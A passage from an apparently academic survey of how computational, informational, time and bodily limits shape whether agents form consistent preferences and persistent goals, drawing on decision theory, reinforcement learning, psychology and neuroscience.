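In *Rational agents are the quickest* (2015), Mandler allowed more general criteria, which compare options in pairs and need not be consistent themselves. The agent applies the criteria in sequence and chooses by the first one that ranks the pair. Mandler then limited how finely each criterion can discriminate and called a sequence quick if it uses the fewest criteria possible under that limit. A complete and transitive ranking has a quick sequence under every limit, while any other set of preferences lacks one under at least one limit.

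Suppose each criterion can only sort the three cars into two groups and rank one group above the other. Two criteria can then produce any strict ranking of the cars, but no number of them can produce the buyer's cycle. The first criterion to separate the cars puts one on its own, and that car either beats both others or loses to both, but in the cycle every car beats one and loses to one. If a criterion could instead rank each pair separately, a single criterion would produce the cycle as easily as a ranking.

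So "quickest" means that only consistent preferences are sure to be quick under every limit on discrimination, though an inconsistent agent does not always take longer. In another paper, Mandler found that coarse criteria typically take less total effort even though the agent needs more of them, and that criteria with two categories are the most efficient. Two-category criteria also produce rational choices. An agent free to choose its criteria would then have reason to use these for their efficiency, and they would also make it consistent.

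### Many linked decisions

The number of options can grow very quickly when an agent makes several decisions at once. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, point out that ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products. They conclude that complete and consistent preferences are beyond the computing power of people and machines in most situations. They argue that saying people only behave as if they were maximising does not avoid this problem, because someone whose choices always matched the solution to an intractable problem would have solved it.

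The difficulty comes from the links between goods, not from the number of bundles alone. A shopper can rank all 1,024 bundles with a checklist of ten questions asked in order, such as "does it contain bread?" and "does it contain milk?". But this shopper gives up everything else for bread and values milk the same with or without cereal.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) makes this precise. An agent faces *n* decisions, each a choice among a few gambles, and cares about the combined result. With two gambles per decision, thirty decisions allow about a billion combinations, although a description of the gambles fits on a page. Camara limits computing time, counting a pattern of choice as tractable if a program can produce it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. "Rational" means satisfying all the expected utility axioms.

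One of Camara's examples is a consumer who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils and doesn't mind which. For each of two fruits, the consumer chooses whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. The same coin flip decides both, so choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit. A consumer who considers each fruit separately sees no difference between heads and tails and may choose heads for both, which leaves them with nothing half the time.

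If a long list of equally likely events replaces the coin, and each gamble pays out in some of them, the best combination covers as many events as possible. Finding that combination is at least as hard as a relative of the 3-SAT problem in which each condition involves two variables and the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each fruit stands for a variable, its two gambles for true and false, and each event for a condition. A consumer who always found the best combination quickly could therefore solve that problem quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

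Camara proved that the same difficulty arises for every utility function that treats the decisions as interchangeable, unless it is a sum with one term per decision. An agent that maximises such a sum can make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

If an investor cares only about total income from many assets, satisfies the axioms and chooses in a reasonable time, the utility of total income must be a straight line. The investor is then risk neutral and values an even chance of $200 or nothing exactly as much as $100 for certain. A cautious investor could still bracket narrowly, for instance by adding up the square roots of the income from each asset. But a dollar from each of two assets would then have a utility of 2, and two dollars from one asset a utility of only 1.41, so the investor would rank lists of incomes consistently but not totals.

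When decisions are not interchangeable, the utility function can link some of them. Someone deciding where to live and whether to buy snow boots, petrol and a hammock can plan the purchases separately for each city and then compare cities. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing. The limit on links can be defined using a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that the utility function does not separate. Dots can be deleted, and connected dots merged, until every remaining dot is joined to every other. If an agent is both rational and tractable, the largest number of dots that can remain must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, which means its utility function nearly separates across decisions. This result relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

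### Tractable, nearly optimal or rational

An agent whose real aims are not separable could still satisfy the axioms by acting on a different, separable utility function. Camara proved that, for many objectives, the share of the best attainable result that such an agent can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

An investor's choices can illustrate the construction in the proof. Suppose there are 100 assets and 102 equally likely events, and the investor's real objective is the square root of total income. For each asset, the investor chooses between two contracts. The first pays $1 in a single event, which is different for each asset. The second pays $1 in either of two events, which are the same for every asset. An investor who considers each asset separately and prefers more money will always choose the second contract, because it pays twice as often. This yields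 $100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise nothing, so the expected value of the objective is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. Always choosing the first contract yields $1 with probability 100/102, for an expected value of about 0.98.

A simple method does much better. It goes through the assets in order and makes the best choice given the earlier ones, as if all later assets would pay nothing. It takes the second contract for the first asset. For the second asset, another contract of that type would add only √2 − 1, or about 0.41, in each of two events, while the first type adds 1 in a new event. So it takes the first type from then on and ends up with 101/102, or about 0.99, the best possible result here. Camara showed that this method guarantees at least half of the best result whenever more income never hurts and returns diminish.

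But its choices violate the continuity axiom. It settles the first asset before considering the second, so no improvement in the second can make up for even a tiny loss on the first. Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many objectives, an agent can be any two of tractable, rational and approximately optimal, but not all three. The proof assumes another standard conjecture, somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

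One might object to judging a method by its worst case, as computer scientists do, because that case may be rare. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop the method after a minute and, if it had produced no answer, settle for something worse. Camara replies that this agent is tractable but not rational, because the axioms require the best choice every time. The objection is therefore to the definition of rationality, not tractability.

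That is a correct defence of the theorem, but an agent that is consistent in 99% of its choices would count as coherent for most practical purposes, and the theorem does not establish how common the hard cases are. The result also depends on the collection of menus growing without limit, since a program could store the best choice from each menu in any fixed, finite collection. Camara also notes that Echenique, Golovin and Wierman found no such restriction in ordinary consumer choice, where tractable preferences can explain any finite set of purchases that some utility function explains.

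Another objection is that people are not computer programs. Camara answers that the argument assumes only that people cannot quickly solve problems believed to be fundamentally hard. If someone could make the supposedly intractable choices, we could translate those problems into menus and read the solutions from that person's choices.

### How the assumptions differ

Choosing the best of ten options takes nine states for an agent that sees each option once, four yes-or-no properties for one that sees them all together, and twelve transitions for one that can browse indefinitely with suitable attributes. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. An agent with little memory may find a ranking hard to follow when it sees each option only once and easy when it can look again. For a single choice, a moderate limit therefore allows a ranking and can exclude more complicated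 rules that also ignore order. Under a severe limit, the choice under the best available rule depends on the order of the options.

Camara's agent differs in having as much memory as it can use in the time available. Its difficulty comes from the links between decisions. Whether its computing limit is moderate or severe depends on how many linked decisions it faces, since a budget that is ample for ten may be far too small for a thousand. The same agent might choose consistently among ten flights but not among combinations of flights, hotels and meetings. It could restore consistency by deciding almost everything separately, but it might miss most of what it wanted from the trip.

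## Limited information per decision

Even an agent that makes every decision separately has to find out what each situation calls for, and it may be able to take in very little information. Suppose a robot waiter works in a café so noisy that it can barely make out the orders. Nine customers in ten order coffee and the rest order tea. If the robot hears nothing, it does best by bringing everyone coffee, which is right 90% of the time. A visitor might conclude that the robot had a goal of serving coffee, when it simply couldn't tell which customers ordered tea.

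The robot has too little information for each decision. Limiting the length of its policy would not have this effect, because "bring what the customer ordered" is a short rule. A better memory of earlier customers would not help the robot hear the next one.

### A price on information

The usual model of this limit, in which the policy is a channel from situation to action, comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that works out how few errors a channel can make when it carries a limited number of bits. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains that the version for decisions looks for the channel that earns the most reward instead of the one that makes the fewest errors. The agent maximises

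E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] − *λI*(*S*; *A*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent can expect from action *a* in situation *s*, and E is the average over all the situations it meets. *I*(*S*; *A*) is the mutual information between situation and action, and *λ* is the penalty per bit, in units of reward. Raising *λ* has the same effect as tightening a cap on the number of bits.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this mutual information the policy's complexity, and they call an agent's efforts to reduce it policy compression. With information measured in bits, the best policy takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

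π(*a*|*s*) = *P*(*a*) 2<sup>*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*</sup> / *Z*(*s*).

*P*(*a*) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations, which can be thought of as its default. The power of 2 favours actions with high reward in the current situation, and *Z*(*s*) scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty on information is small, *λ* is small and the power of 2 dominates, so the agent does what suits the situation. When the penalty is large, the agent mostly does what it usually does. The default and the policy depend on each other, so the usual method is to guess the default, work out the policy, recalculate the default and repeat until neither changes.

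### Coffee and tea

The robot waiter earns a reward of 1 for each correct drink. Getting every order right takes all the information in an order, which is

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The robot can be right 95% of the time without resolving all of that uncertainty. A 5% chance of error corresponds to 0.29 bits by the same formula, so the robot needs only the remaining 0.18 bits per order. That is enough to halve its errors, and it is well under half of the information needed to eliminate them.

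Nearly all the remaining errors affect customers who order tea. The robot reaches 95% accuracy when the penalty per bit, *λ*, is about 0.24 of the value of a correct drink, which makes 2<sup>1/*λ*</sup> equal to 19. It then brings coffee about 94.4% of the time overall. When a customer orders tea, coffee has a weight of 0.944 and tea has a weight of 0.056 × 19, or about 1.06. Customers who order tea therefore get it only 53% of the time, while those who order coffee get it 99.7% of the time. If the penalty per bit is more than about 0.32 of the value of a correct drink, the robot ignores orders and always brings coffee.

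More information can therefore make the robot's choices less consistent. With no information, its choices fit a ranking that puts serving coffee above serving tea. With 0.47 bits or more, they fit a ranking that puts correct drinks above incorrect ones. In between, it brings tea to some tea drinkers and coffee to others, which fits neither ranking. How often tea drinkers get tea also depends on what other customers order. At the same information penalty of 0.24, they get tea 95% of the time if half the customers order it, 53% if a tenth do, and never if a twentieth or fewer do.

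The deaf robot has no internal goal of serving coffee either. It always serves coffee because that is usually the right order, and if tea became more common, it would do better to always serve tea. A shortage of information also does not produce a single-minded agent when the goals are equally common, because always serving coffee and tossing a coin would then both be right half the time without using any information.

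*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) splits an observer's uncertainty about a goal into two parts. One comes from goals that lead to the same policy, and the other from policies that the behaviour so far has not distinguished. When a visitor tries to infer the orders from the deaf robot's behaviour, all 0.47 bits of uncertainty come from goals that lead to the same policy, so no amount of observation reduces them.

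Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, found a similar fixation in an agent that was unsure of the rewards from three options and whose best guesses were −1, 0 and 1. They limited how much the agent's detailed beliefs could influence its choice. When the limit was loose, the agent explored all three options. As the limit tightened, it dropped the option with the lowest estimate, then the middle one, until it always chose the one with the highest.

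As the penalty on using information increases further, the agent's choices become random. This randomness seems to come from the algorithm rather than the information limit, since always taking the best-looking option also uses no information and earns more reward. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and makes a fixed number of updates, which hardly change them when the penalty is very high.

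### Goals in a building with several rooms

The robot waiter has two goals and two actions, but an agent may have hundreds of goals and only a few actions. Van Dijk (2013) studied this case in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*. The agent moves in four directions through a grid world divided into rooms. Its goal can be any cell, so identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits. Van Dijk looked for the policy that uses the least information about the goal per move while still reaching every goal by a shortest route.

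This policy uses only 1.06 bits per move on average. The agent must store the whole goal somewhere, but most of the goal's details don't matter for the next move. For example, someone walking from the ground floor to a desk on the fourth floor at first needs to know only that the stairs are on the left.

The limit also changes which of the shortest routes the agent takes. An agent that picks among them at random spreads out across the rooms, whereas one that saves information tends to keep to cells in line with the doorways, where it can make the same move for many goals. Van Dijk calls this ritualised behaviour. It adds no extra moves, so in this case the habit doesn't conflict with the goal.

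Van Dijk then measured where the agent needs new information about its goal and where it can discard old information. Both happen at doorways. On the way to another room, the agent needs to know only which door to use. Once it reaches that door, it can forget which one it was and look up where in the room the goal is. In cells where the paths between different doorways cross, the agent needs new information but has nothing to discard. Engineers often choose doorways as sub-goals by hand, but here the agent's limits make them stand out.

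In another test, the agent had to sort all its goals into a few groups and choose its moves knowing only which group its current goal was in. With six groups in a world of six rooms, the groups largely matched the rooms. Van Dijk scored each grouping by how much of its possible information it carried, and in regular worlds with four, six and nine rooms, the best number of groups equalled the number of rooms. This score is weaker evidence than the match between groups and rooms, because each goal belonged to exactly one group and the score therefore measures only how equal the groups are in size. In an irregular world with six rooms, seven groups scored best because they split the largest room in two.

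The agent in these results has an internal goal throughout, since changing the stored cell redirects it, but van Dijk supplied that cell. The limit affects how the agent uses its goal, with a coarse version for most of the trip and the details at the end. Van Dijk argues separately for why there should be a goal at all. Entering the kitchen does not determine whether a person makes tea or a sandwich, so any organism that can switch between such patterns of behaviour must have some internal state that selects one. He thinks this holds even for a nematode worm.

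Penalizing information use also changes which goals are close together. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for the information an agent uses along the way to the penalty for its moves. For example, an agent on a five-by-five grid can reach the north-east corner without ever checking where it is. It can toss a coin at every step to choose between north and east, because the outer walls stop it from overshooting. From the opposite corner this takes about 10.2 moves on average, compared with 8 for an agent that watches its position. A goal in the middle of the grid is at most four moves away, but the agent has to know which side of the goal it is on.

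Archer and colleagues compare a fixed rule like this to following a compass bearing. When using information is heavily penalised, the best route may be longer but simpler. They also look for routes along which the agent reaches every intermediate point as efficiently as if that point were its only goal. An agent that has learned such a route can use it for several goals, so a limit on information gives it a reason to organise its goals by the routes they share.

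A limit can also lead an agent to add goals. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, consider an agent that can depart from its default policy by at most 1 bit per step. The agent moves along a line for 30 steps from position 0, and its goal is to finish near position 2 and avoid −2. When they move the target to 2.5, every policy that favours it enough departs too far from the default. Their algorithm then inserts an intermediate goal that the agent can reach. Once the agent adopts the policy for that goal as its new default, it can reach the target at 2.5. Amir and colleagues designed the algorithm to split goals, so their example gives a reason for limited agents to have intermediate goals but is not evidence that such agents will form them.

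### Familiar actions in people

People and animals tend to repeat an action they have often taken, even when it no longer benefits them. Psychologists call this perseveration. The formula for the best limited policy predicts it, because the default makes common actions more likely in every situation, including those where they are wrong.

Lai and Gershman tested this prediction with 200 people who learned online, by trial and error, which of three keys was right for each of three images. In the first task, one image appeared in 60% of trials and the others in 20% each. When people made a mistake on a rarer image, they tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was rewarded just as often. The bias was small, with an average difference of 0.25 of a standard deviation for one rarer image and 0.15 for the other. It disappeared when all three images were equally frequent.

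In the second task, one key always gave a reward for all three images, but two of the images also had another key that always gave a reward. People preferred the shared key by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. They used fewer bits and earned more than when each image had its own key.

The third task added time pressure. Two images had the same best key, and the third had a different one. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, the number of bits people used fell by 0.50 standard deviations, and they earned less. They also pressed the key shared by the first two images more often when they saw the third. Standard learning models with no penalty for using information do not predict these preferences.

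Preferring one of two keys that give the same reward is compatible with any ranking of rewards. But under time pressure, people gave up some reward to press a familiar key, so the limit made their choices fit a ranking of rewards less well. The bias could still be useful. Among people who used little information in the first task, those with a stronger bias gained more from the uneven mix of images (correlation 0.32). People who used more information showed no such link.

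Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, explains similar behaviour differently. Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 people, most of whom had to learn which key to press for each of two to six images at once. With few images, people avoided repeating their mistakes. With six, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that included six images. In two datasets, people late in learning were even more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one.

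The best-fitting model combines working memory, which learns quickly but holds little, with a habit process that strengthens the link between an image and a key each time the person presses that key for that image, whether or not the press is rewarded. The habit process alone would perform no better than chance, but working memory leads people to press the right key often enough for the habit process to learn it. Models that learn from reward failed to reproduce the pattern of mistakes, even when Collins added policy compression to them.

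If Collins is right, a shortage of information per decision is not the main reason for these habits. A person with a separate habit for each of six images uses a lot of information about which image is on the screen but ignores what the key press earned. An agent can therefore have strong habits and high mutual information at the same time, although low mutual information does imply that it behaves similarly in different situations. On either account, the shortage leads people to repeat actions, which is not the same as persistently pursuing an aim.

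### Training with an information penalty

Engineers sometimes deliberately limit the information an agent can use, hoping that relying on fewer details will help it cope better with change. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* by subtracting a penalty for mutual information from the reward. They compared their method, the capacity-limited actor-critic, with a popular method that rewards randomness and with a version whose information penalty fades during training.

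Malloy and colleagues designed their first test to bring out the difference between the methods. The agent moves along a chain of five positions. At each one it picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depends on how close that number is to a hidden value. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers drew new hidden values from the same distribution. In the last round, the limited agents started badly but improved quickly and overtook both alternatives. The limited agents seem to have learned what a typical hidden value is and used it as a starting point.

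They also trained a simulated four-legged walker and a robot that balances a double pendulum, then changed friction, mass, force and gravity by up to 5%, or by 5% to 10%. The limited agents kept more of their performance than the others. The difference was clearest with the walker, though this comparison used only eight walkers per method.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a less favourable result. Their agents crossed a frozen lake with holes, or a path beside a cliff. Each agent faced 20 versions of its world in turn, with the hazards in different places, and had 100 attempts at each. Agents with little or no penalty had the largest drops in score when the world changed, but also reached the highest scores before the next change. As the penalty rose, the drops shrank and the final scores fell steadily.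 With a strong penalty, agents sometimes did better just after a change than before it, because they were still learning when the change came.

The limited agents therefore had less performance to lose, which explains some of their stability. The two studies' results may differ because different things stayed the same when the environment changed. In the chain, new hidden values resembled the old ones, so a default action was a good first guess. On the lake, an agent needs to know where the holes are, and a default action can't provide that information.

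Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, limited only how much information about its goal the agent uses. Alongside the main policy, they trained a default policy that does not receive the goal as input. The main policy is penalized for departing from the default. The average size of these departures is at least the mutual information between goal and action, so the penalty also discourages the agent from letting the goal affect its actions unless doing so increases reward enough to offset the penalty.

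In most of their experiments, the default could sense only the agent's own body, and it learned to walk without knowing where to go. Four-legged and humanoid agents learned considerably faster with such a default when they earned rewards only for reaching a target. Agents with simple bodies or continuous feedback showed little or no gain. When a four-legged agent visited a series of targets, its actions stayed close to the default between targets and differed sharply from it near each one, where the agent had to stop and turn. A default learned on one task also sped up learning on another, especially when the two tasks were similar.

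Galashov and colleagues found the same kind of reuse in mazes and other visual tasks with 648 possible actions. Even a default that received no input helped. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, which is a good way to explore a maze. The default gave no benefit when they gave the agent a smaller, hand-picked set of actions that already favoured forward movement.

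The walking agent has an internal goal in the sense used here, since moving the target changes its route. But its default policy, the part it can reuse in other tasks, contains no goal. An information penalty favours this division because walking is mostly the same wherever the agent is going.

A policy can also lose its goal entirely. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies that receive a goal as an input. They used recorded behaviour as training data and treated each later situation in a recording as if it had been the goal of the earlier actions. The further away such a goal is, the less information it gives about the present action. For instance, the final arrangement of three objects does not show in which of six possible orders a robot placed them. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions,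 this information never increases with distance.

They then gave the trained policies a perfect planner that supplied a series of nearby goals. Policies that had learned by imitation from distant goals did much worse even on these easy steps, while policies trained with rewards suffered less. In both kinds of policy, training on distant goals made actions depend more on the current situation and less on the goal. To test whether this caused the failures, Zhou and colleagues trained long-range policies to respond to their inputs the same way as a policy trained only on nearby goals. Performance improved considerably across 16 environments.

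The training data lacks information here, rather than the agent lacking capacity, but the result resembles the deaf waiter. When the goal provides little information about the right action, training can produce a policy that mostly ignores the goal. This is a problem for the idea that an agent with long-range aims will be more goal-directed, at least if it learns by imitation.

### Habits and the devaluation test

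It matters whether compression produces habits or goal-directed action, because psychologists contrast the two. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) explains that the same action can come from either, and that researchers commonly tell them apart by outcome devaluation, which tests whether behaviour responds to an outcome's current value. For example, they might let a rat eat its fill and then check whether it still presses a lever for food, as it would out of habit.

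The same test applies to the robot waiter. Suppose it uses 0.18 bits per order, and the café's owner stops rewarding it for coffee. It should then bring everyone tea, which earns the full reward from the tea drinkers and needs no information. If the robot updates the value of each drink but not its default, it would fail the test, because it still brings coffee to 94% of the customers who order it and to 47% of those who order tea. As it serves more tea, its default shifts, and eventually it brings tea to everyone.

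The formula describes the best policy for a given set of rewards but doesn't specify how quickly the agent's default adjusts when the rewards change. In Wu and Sims's agents, the default is a running average of past actions, so it always lags behind. An agent that recalculated everything from its current rewards would pass the test no matter how few bits it used per decision, but it would need far more computation.

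Malloy and colleagues, like Wu and Sims, changed the physics of the world or the position of its hazards but left the agent's rewards the same. Their results are evidence that an information limit can help an agent transfer useful actions to a new world. Testing whether the agent also keeps a goal would require devaluation, which neither group tried. They would have to make the old goal worthless and measure how long the agent kept pursuing it.

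## Limited deliberation time and a single body

Recalculating every choice from current rewards takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. A robot that spends ten minutes working out the best route to a parked van may find that the van has left. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that limited time gives agents a reason to keep their plans, which supports persistence. An agent's body can also move in only one direction at a time. Others have argued that having a single body forces an agent to settle conflicts between its aims, which seems to support consistency more than persistence.

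### Plans that resist reconsideration

A real agent needs time to compare its options, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that some change will undermine the assumptions it started from. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) raise this problem for the usual model in decision theory, in which an agent compares its options by expected utility whenever it has to act. They accept that the model may suit an agent with unlimited computing power.

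Their remedy comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger, incomplete plans. Suppose someone plans to attend a meeting at one o'clock. The plan gives her a definite problem to work on, which is how to get there by one. It also rules out a long lunch across town without her having to consider how good the lunch would be. And she can make other arrangements assuming she will be at the meeting.

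A plan saves thought in this way only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering it. The agent's plans also have to fit together, so that it could carry them all out if its beliefs were true. For example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since the buyer can still use a card. Plans should leave out details that the agent can't yet foresee, as long as it fills them in before it has to act.

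Bratman and colleagues turn this idea into an agent design. A quick filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans, and the agent deliberates about the compatible options. It ignores the others unless they meet a preset condition for reopening a plan, called a filter override. The agent is bold when it ignores an incompatible option and cautious when it stops to reconsider its plan.

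Their example is a robot called Rosie, which sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. When it arrives, it finds that the contrast is off. Rosie should reconsider its plan, because turning a knob is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another case, Rosie finds that it could repair the old tube, and after long deliberation it does so. Repair is only slightly better than replacement, so Rosie should have fitted the new tube and moved on to its next job. In a third case, there is a slightly better spare tube on site, but Rosie fits the one it brought without deliberating. That is the right policy if deliberating would have kept it from more important work.

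No override can get every case right. Bratman and colleagues point out that if a robot deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and adopt the new option. The best a designer can do is choose a policy that works well on average. Suppose reconsidering takes ten minutes and one time in five reveals an improvement that saves 40 minutes. The average saving is eight minutes, less than the time spent reconsidering, so the robot should keep its plan. If the improvement saves 100 minutes, the average saving is twenty minutes and the robot should reconsider.

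The spare tube is also a case where persistence works against consistency. Rosie would have picked the better tube if it had arrived without one, but it uses the worse tube because it brought that one. Its choice depends on the plan it had already made, so no ranking of tubes fits both choices. A ranking that also counted deliberation time might fit them.

Stable plans also do not have to serve one final goal. In another of the paper's examples, someone plans to give a lecture, pick up a book, attend a meeting and fetch her child from school. These plans must leave time for one another, but they do not need a common purpose, and she does not need a rate at which she would trade one for another. Once she has carried them out, she can take up quite different aims the next day. A plan may last only an afternoon, and the shortage of time supports persistence only while the plan lasts.

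This argument is about how an agent ought to work, and engineers used it as guidance for design. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe software agents that represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately. In a later article, Bratman distinguished what is rational for reflective people from how to design an artificial planner. He conjectured that it may be appropriate to judge an artificial planner's habits of reconsideration by their consequences.

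Training would not necessarily produce such habits. The Sokoban networks with memory are encouraging because they carried unfinished plans from one move to the next, but they had no separate filter to protect a plan from revision.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated world for testing such policies. An agent on a grid scores points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as it works, at rates the researcher sets.

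In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before thinking again, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and that cautious agents tended to overtake them when it changed fast. Suppose a hole is 20 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes four. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 24 units. A cautious agent that plans before every step arrives after 100, by which time the hole may have gone. If planning takes only one unit, the times are 21 and 40. But if the hole vanishes after the second step, the bold agent still walks the other 18. Slow planning therefore favours boldness, while rapid change gives an agent more reason to be cautious.

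Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each combination had 51 runs of 80,000 time units. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. As the rate of change increased, the advantage rose to a peak and then fell.

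Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some saves little time. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by spending time thinking, but it also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. Increasing commitment improved performance and reducing it did harm only within a certain range, beyond which further changes in either direction made no difference.

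Pollack's committed agents never fell behind, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. The override may explain the difference, because it lets them respond to an exceptional opportunity.

Commitment to plans was useful here even though the agent had several kinds of goal rather than a single aim. In Pollack's version of Tileworld, it had to maintain its fuel and could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes. The experiment doesn't establish that a learning agent would become committed, since the researchers programmed the degree of commitment. Training that selected agents by their scores would probably favour commitment mainly at intermediate rates of change.

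### Several needs and one body

An agent that has to refuel cannot fill holes at the same time. Simon considered this kind of problem in 1956, using an imaginary creature that wanders along branching paths, looks a few moves ahead and must find food before its reserves run out. For illustration, suppose one branching point in 10,000 has food, each move brings 1,000 new points into view three moves away, and the creature can survive 100 moves between meals. It must see food within 97 moves, and its chance of failing is

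0.9999<sup>97,000</sup> ≈ 0.006%.

If the creature also needs water and spends half its time getting it, the chance of failing to find food rises to about 0.8%. A body that can store twice as much food brings that chance back down to about 0.005%.

The creature can meet both needs without an exchange rate between food and water. It explores until a store runs low, looks for what it lacks, fills the store and goes back to exploring. Simon concluded that such a creature needs no utility function to meet several needs. Each need has a level that is good enough, as in satisficing, and the creature attends to one need at a time.

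If the creature always attends to its emptiest store, an observer could still say that it ranks states of its body by the level of the lowest store. Its behavior would then be consistent in a sense, but the ranking is of bodily states, and the creature does not need to represent it. If the creature instead heads for whichever of food and water it sees first, even this ranking does not fit its behavior.

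In 1967 Simon argued that a mind that works on one thing at a time needs two mechanisms to serve several goals. One is a set of rules for when to stop working on a goal, for example when the result is good enough, time runs out or repeated attempts have failed. The other lets urgent events, such as a loud noise or a sudden pain, interrupt the current work, and Simon connected emotion with this kind of interruption. Both mechanisms let the mind switch goals without comparing all of them.

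The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) gives the single body a larger role in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity over time is not a deep fact. She asks what makes someone one agent even at a single moment, when a person may want many things. She considers patients whose brain hemispheres can work separately because surgeons have cut the main connection between them. If the two hemispheres sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would achieve anything, so they have to reach a decision somehow.

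Her second ground for unity is that people who deliberate choose for reasons, rather than just waiting to see which desire is strongest, and so identify with some principle for choosing. She extends the argument over time by pointing out that careers and friendships last for years. A body could house a series of agents, each unified only for a moment, but none could have much of a life unless the others cooperated.

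Sharing a body requires only that the limbs not receive contradictory orders. A coin toss could settle conflicts between the hemispheres, or each hemisphere could control the body on alternate days. Even an orderly vote may not produce a ranking, as could happen if an animal chose where to sleep by counting its needs for warmth, safety and water as votes.

| Need | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
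|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Cave | Tree | Riverbank |
| Safety | Tree | Riverbank | Cave |
| Water | Riverbank | Cave | Tree |

Two of the three prefer the cave to the tree, two prefer the tree to the riverbank, and two prefer the riverbank to the cave. If only two of these places are available each night, the animal always reaches a clear decision, but its choices form a cycle like the car buyer's.

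Korsgaard's case for a more lasting unity therefore depends on deliberation and long projects, neither of which is a capacity limit. She herself compares a person to a state whose citizens have adopted procedures for resolving conflicts and making decisions. Such procedures can work for decades while the citizens still disagree. *The Mind as an Operating System* (2026) makes a similar point using clinical cases of stable internal conflict and concludes that coherent agency requires governance rather than unity.

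### Why a central selector saves wiring

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) begin *The Basal Ganglia* with what they call the selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for a restricted resource. In an animal, the systems for feeding, drinking and escape compete for the same muscles. A brain can resolve such conflicts in several ways, some of which need far more connections than others.

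One solution is for every system to inhibit every other, so that the most active one suppresses its rivals. With *n* systems, this takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections, or 90 for ten systems. A central selector needs only one connection from each system and one back, for a total of 2*n*, or 20 for ten systems. Adding an eleventh system takes 20 more connections in the first design and two in the second. Both designs need six connections for three systems, and the central selector needs fewer connections for four or more.

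Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as such a selector. They do not think all selection happens there. Local circuits may well settle their own conflicts by mutual inhibition, and the wiring argument applies mainly to systems that are far apart.

A central selector has to compare the competing systems on a common scale. Each system signals its urgency, or salience, which depends on the animal's condition and surroundings, and the selector chooses the system with the strongest signal. Because the selector compares single numbers, its preferences at any one moment cannot form a cycle. A shortage of connections favours consistency in this limited sense.

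But the ranking changes with the saliences, for example as the animal eats. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes how the brain continually raises and lowers the importance of different objectives to keep the body in balance. The wiring argument also leaves the competing systems with separate aims, and the selector needs no aim beyond letting the strongest system through.

A selector that always followed the strongest signal could waste much of the animal's time. Suppose food and water are ten minutes apart, and each minute of eating or drinking reduces the corresponding need by one point relative to the other. An animal that starts with equal needs would eat for a minute, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk for ten minutes, drink for a minute or two and walk back. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. The selector can avoid it by boosting the signal for whatever the animal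 is already doing. With a boost of 20 points, the animal stays until the other need is 20 points greater. Once it has settled into a routine, each visit lasts about 40 minutes, and it spends only a fifth of its time walking.

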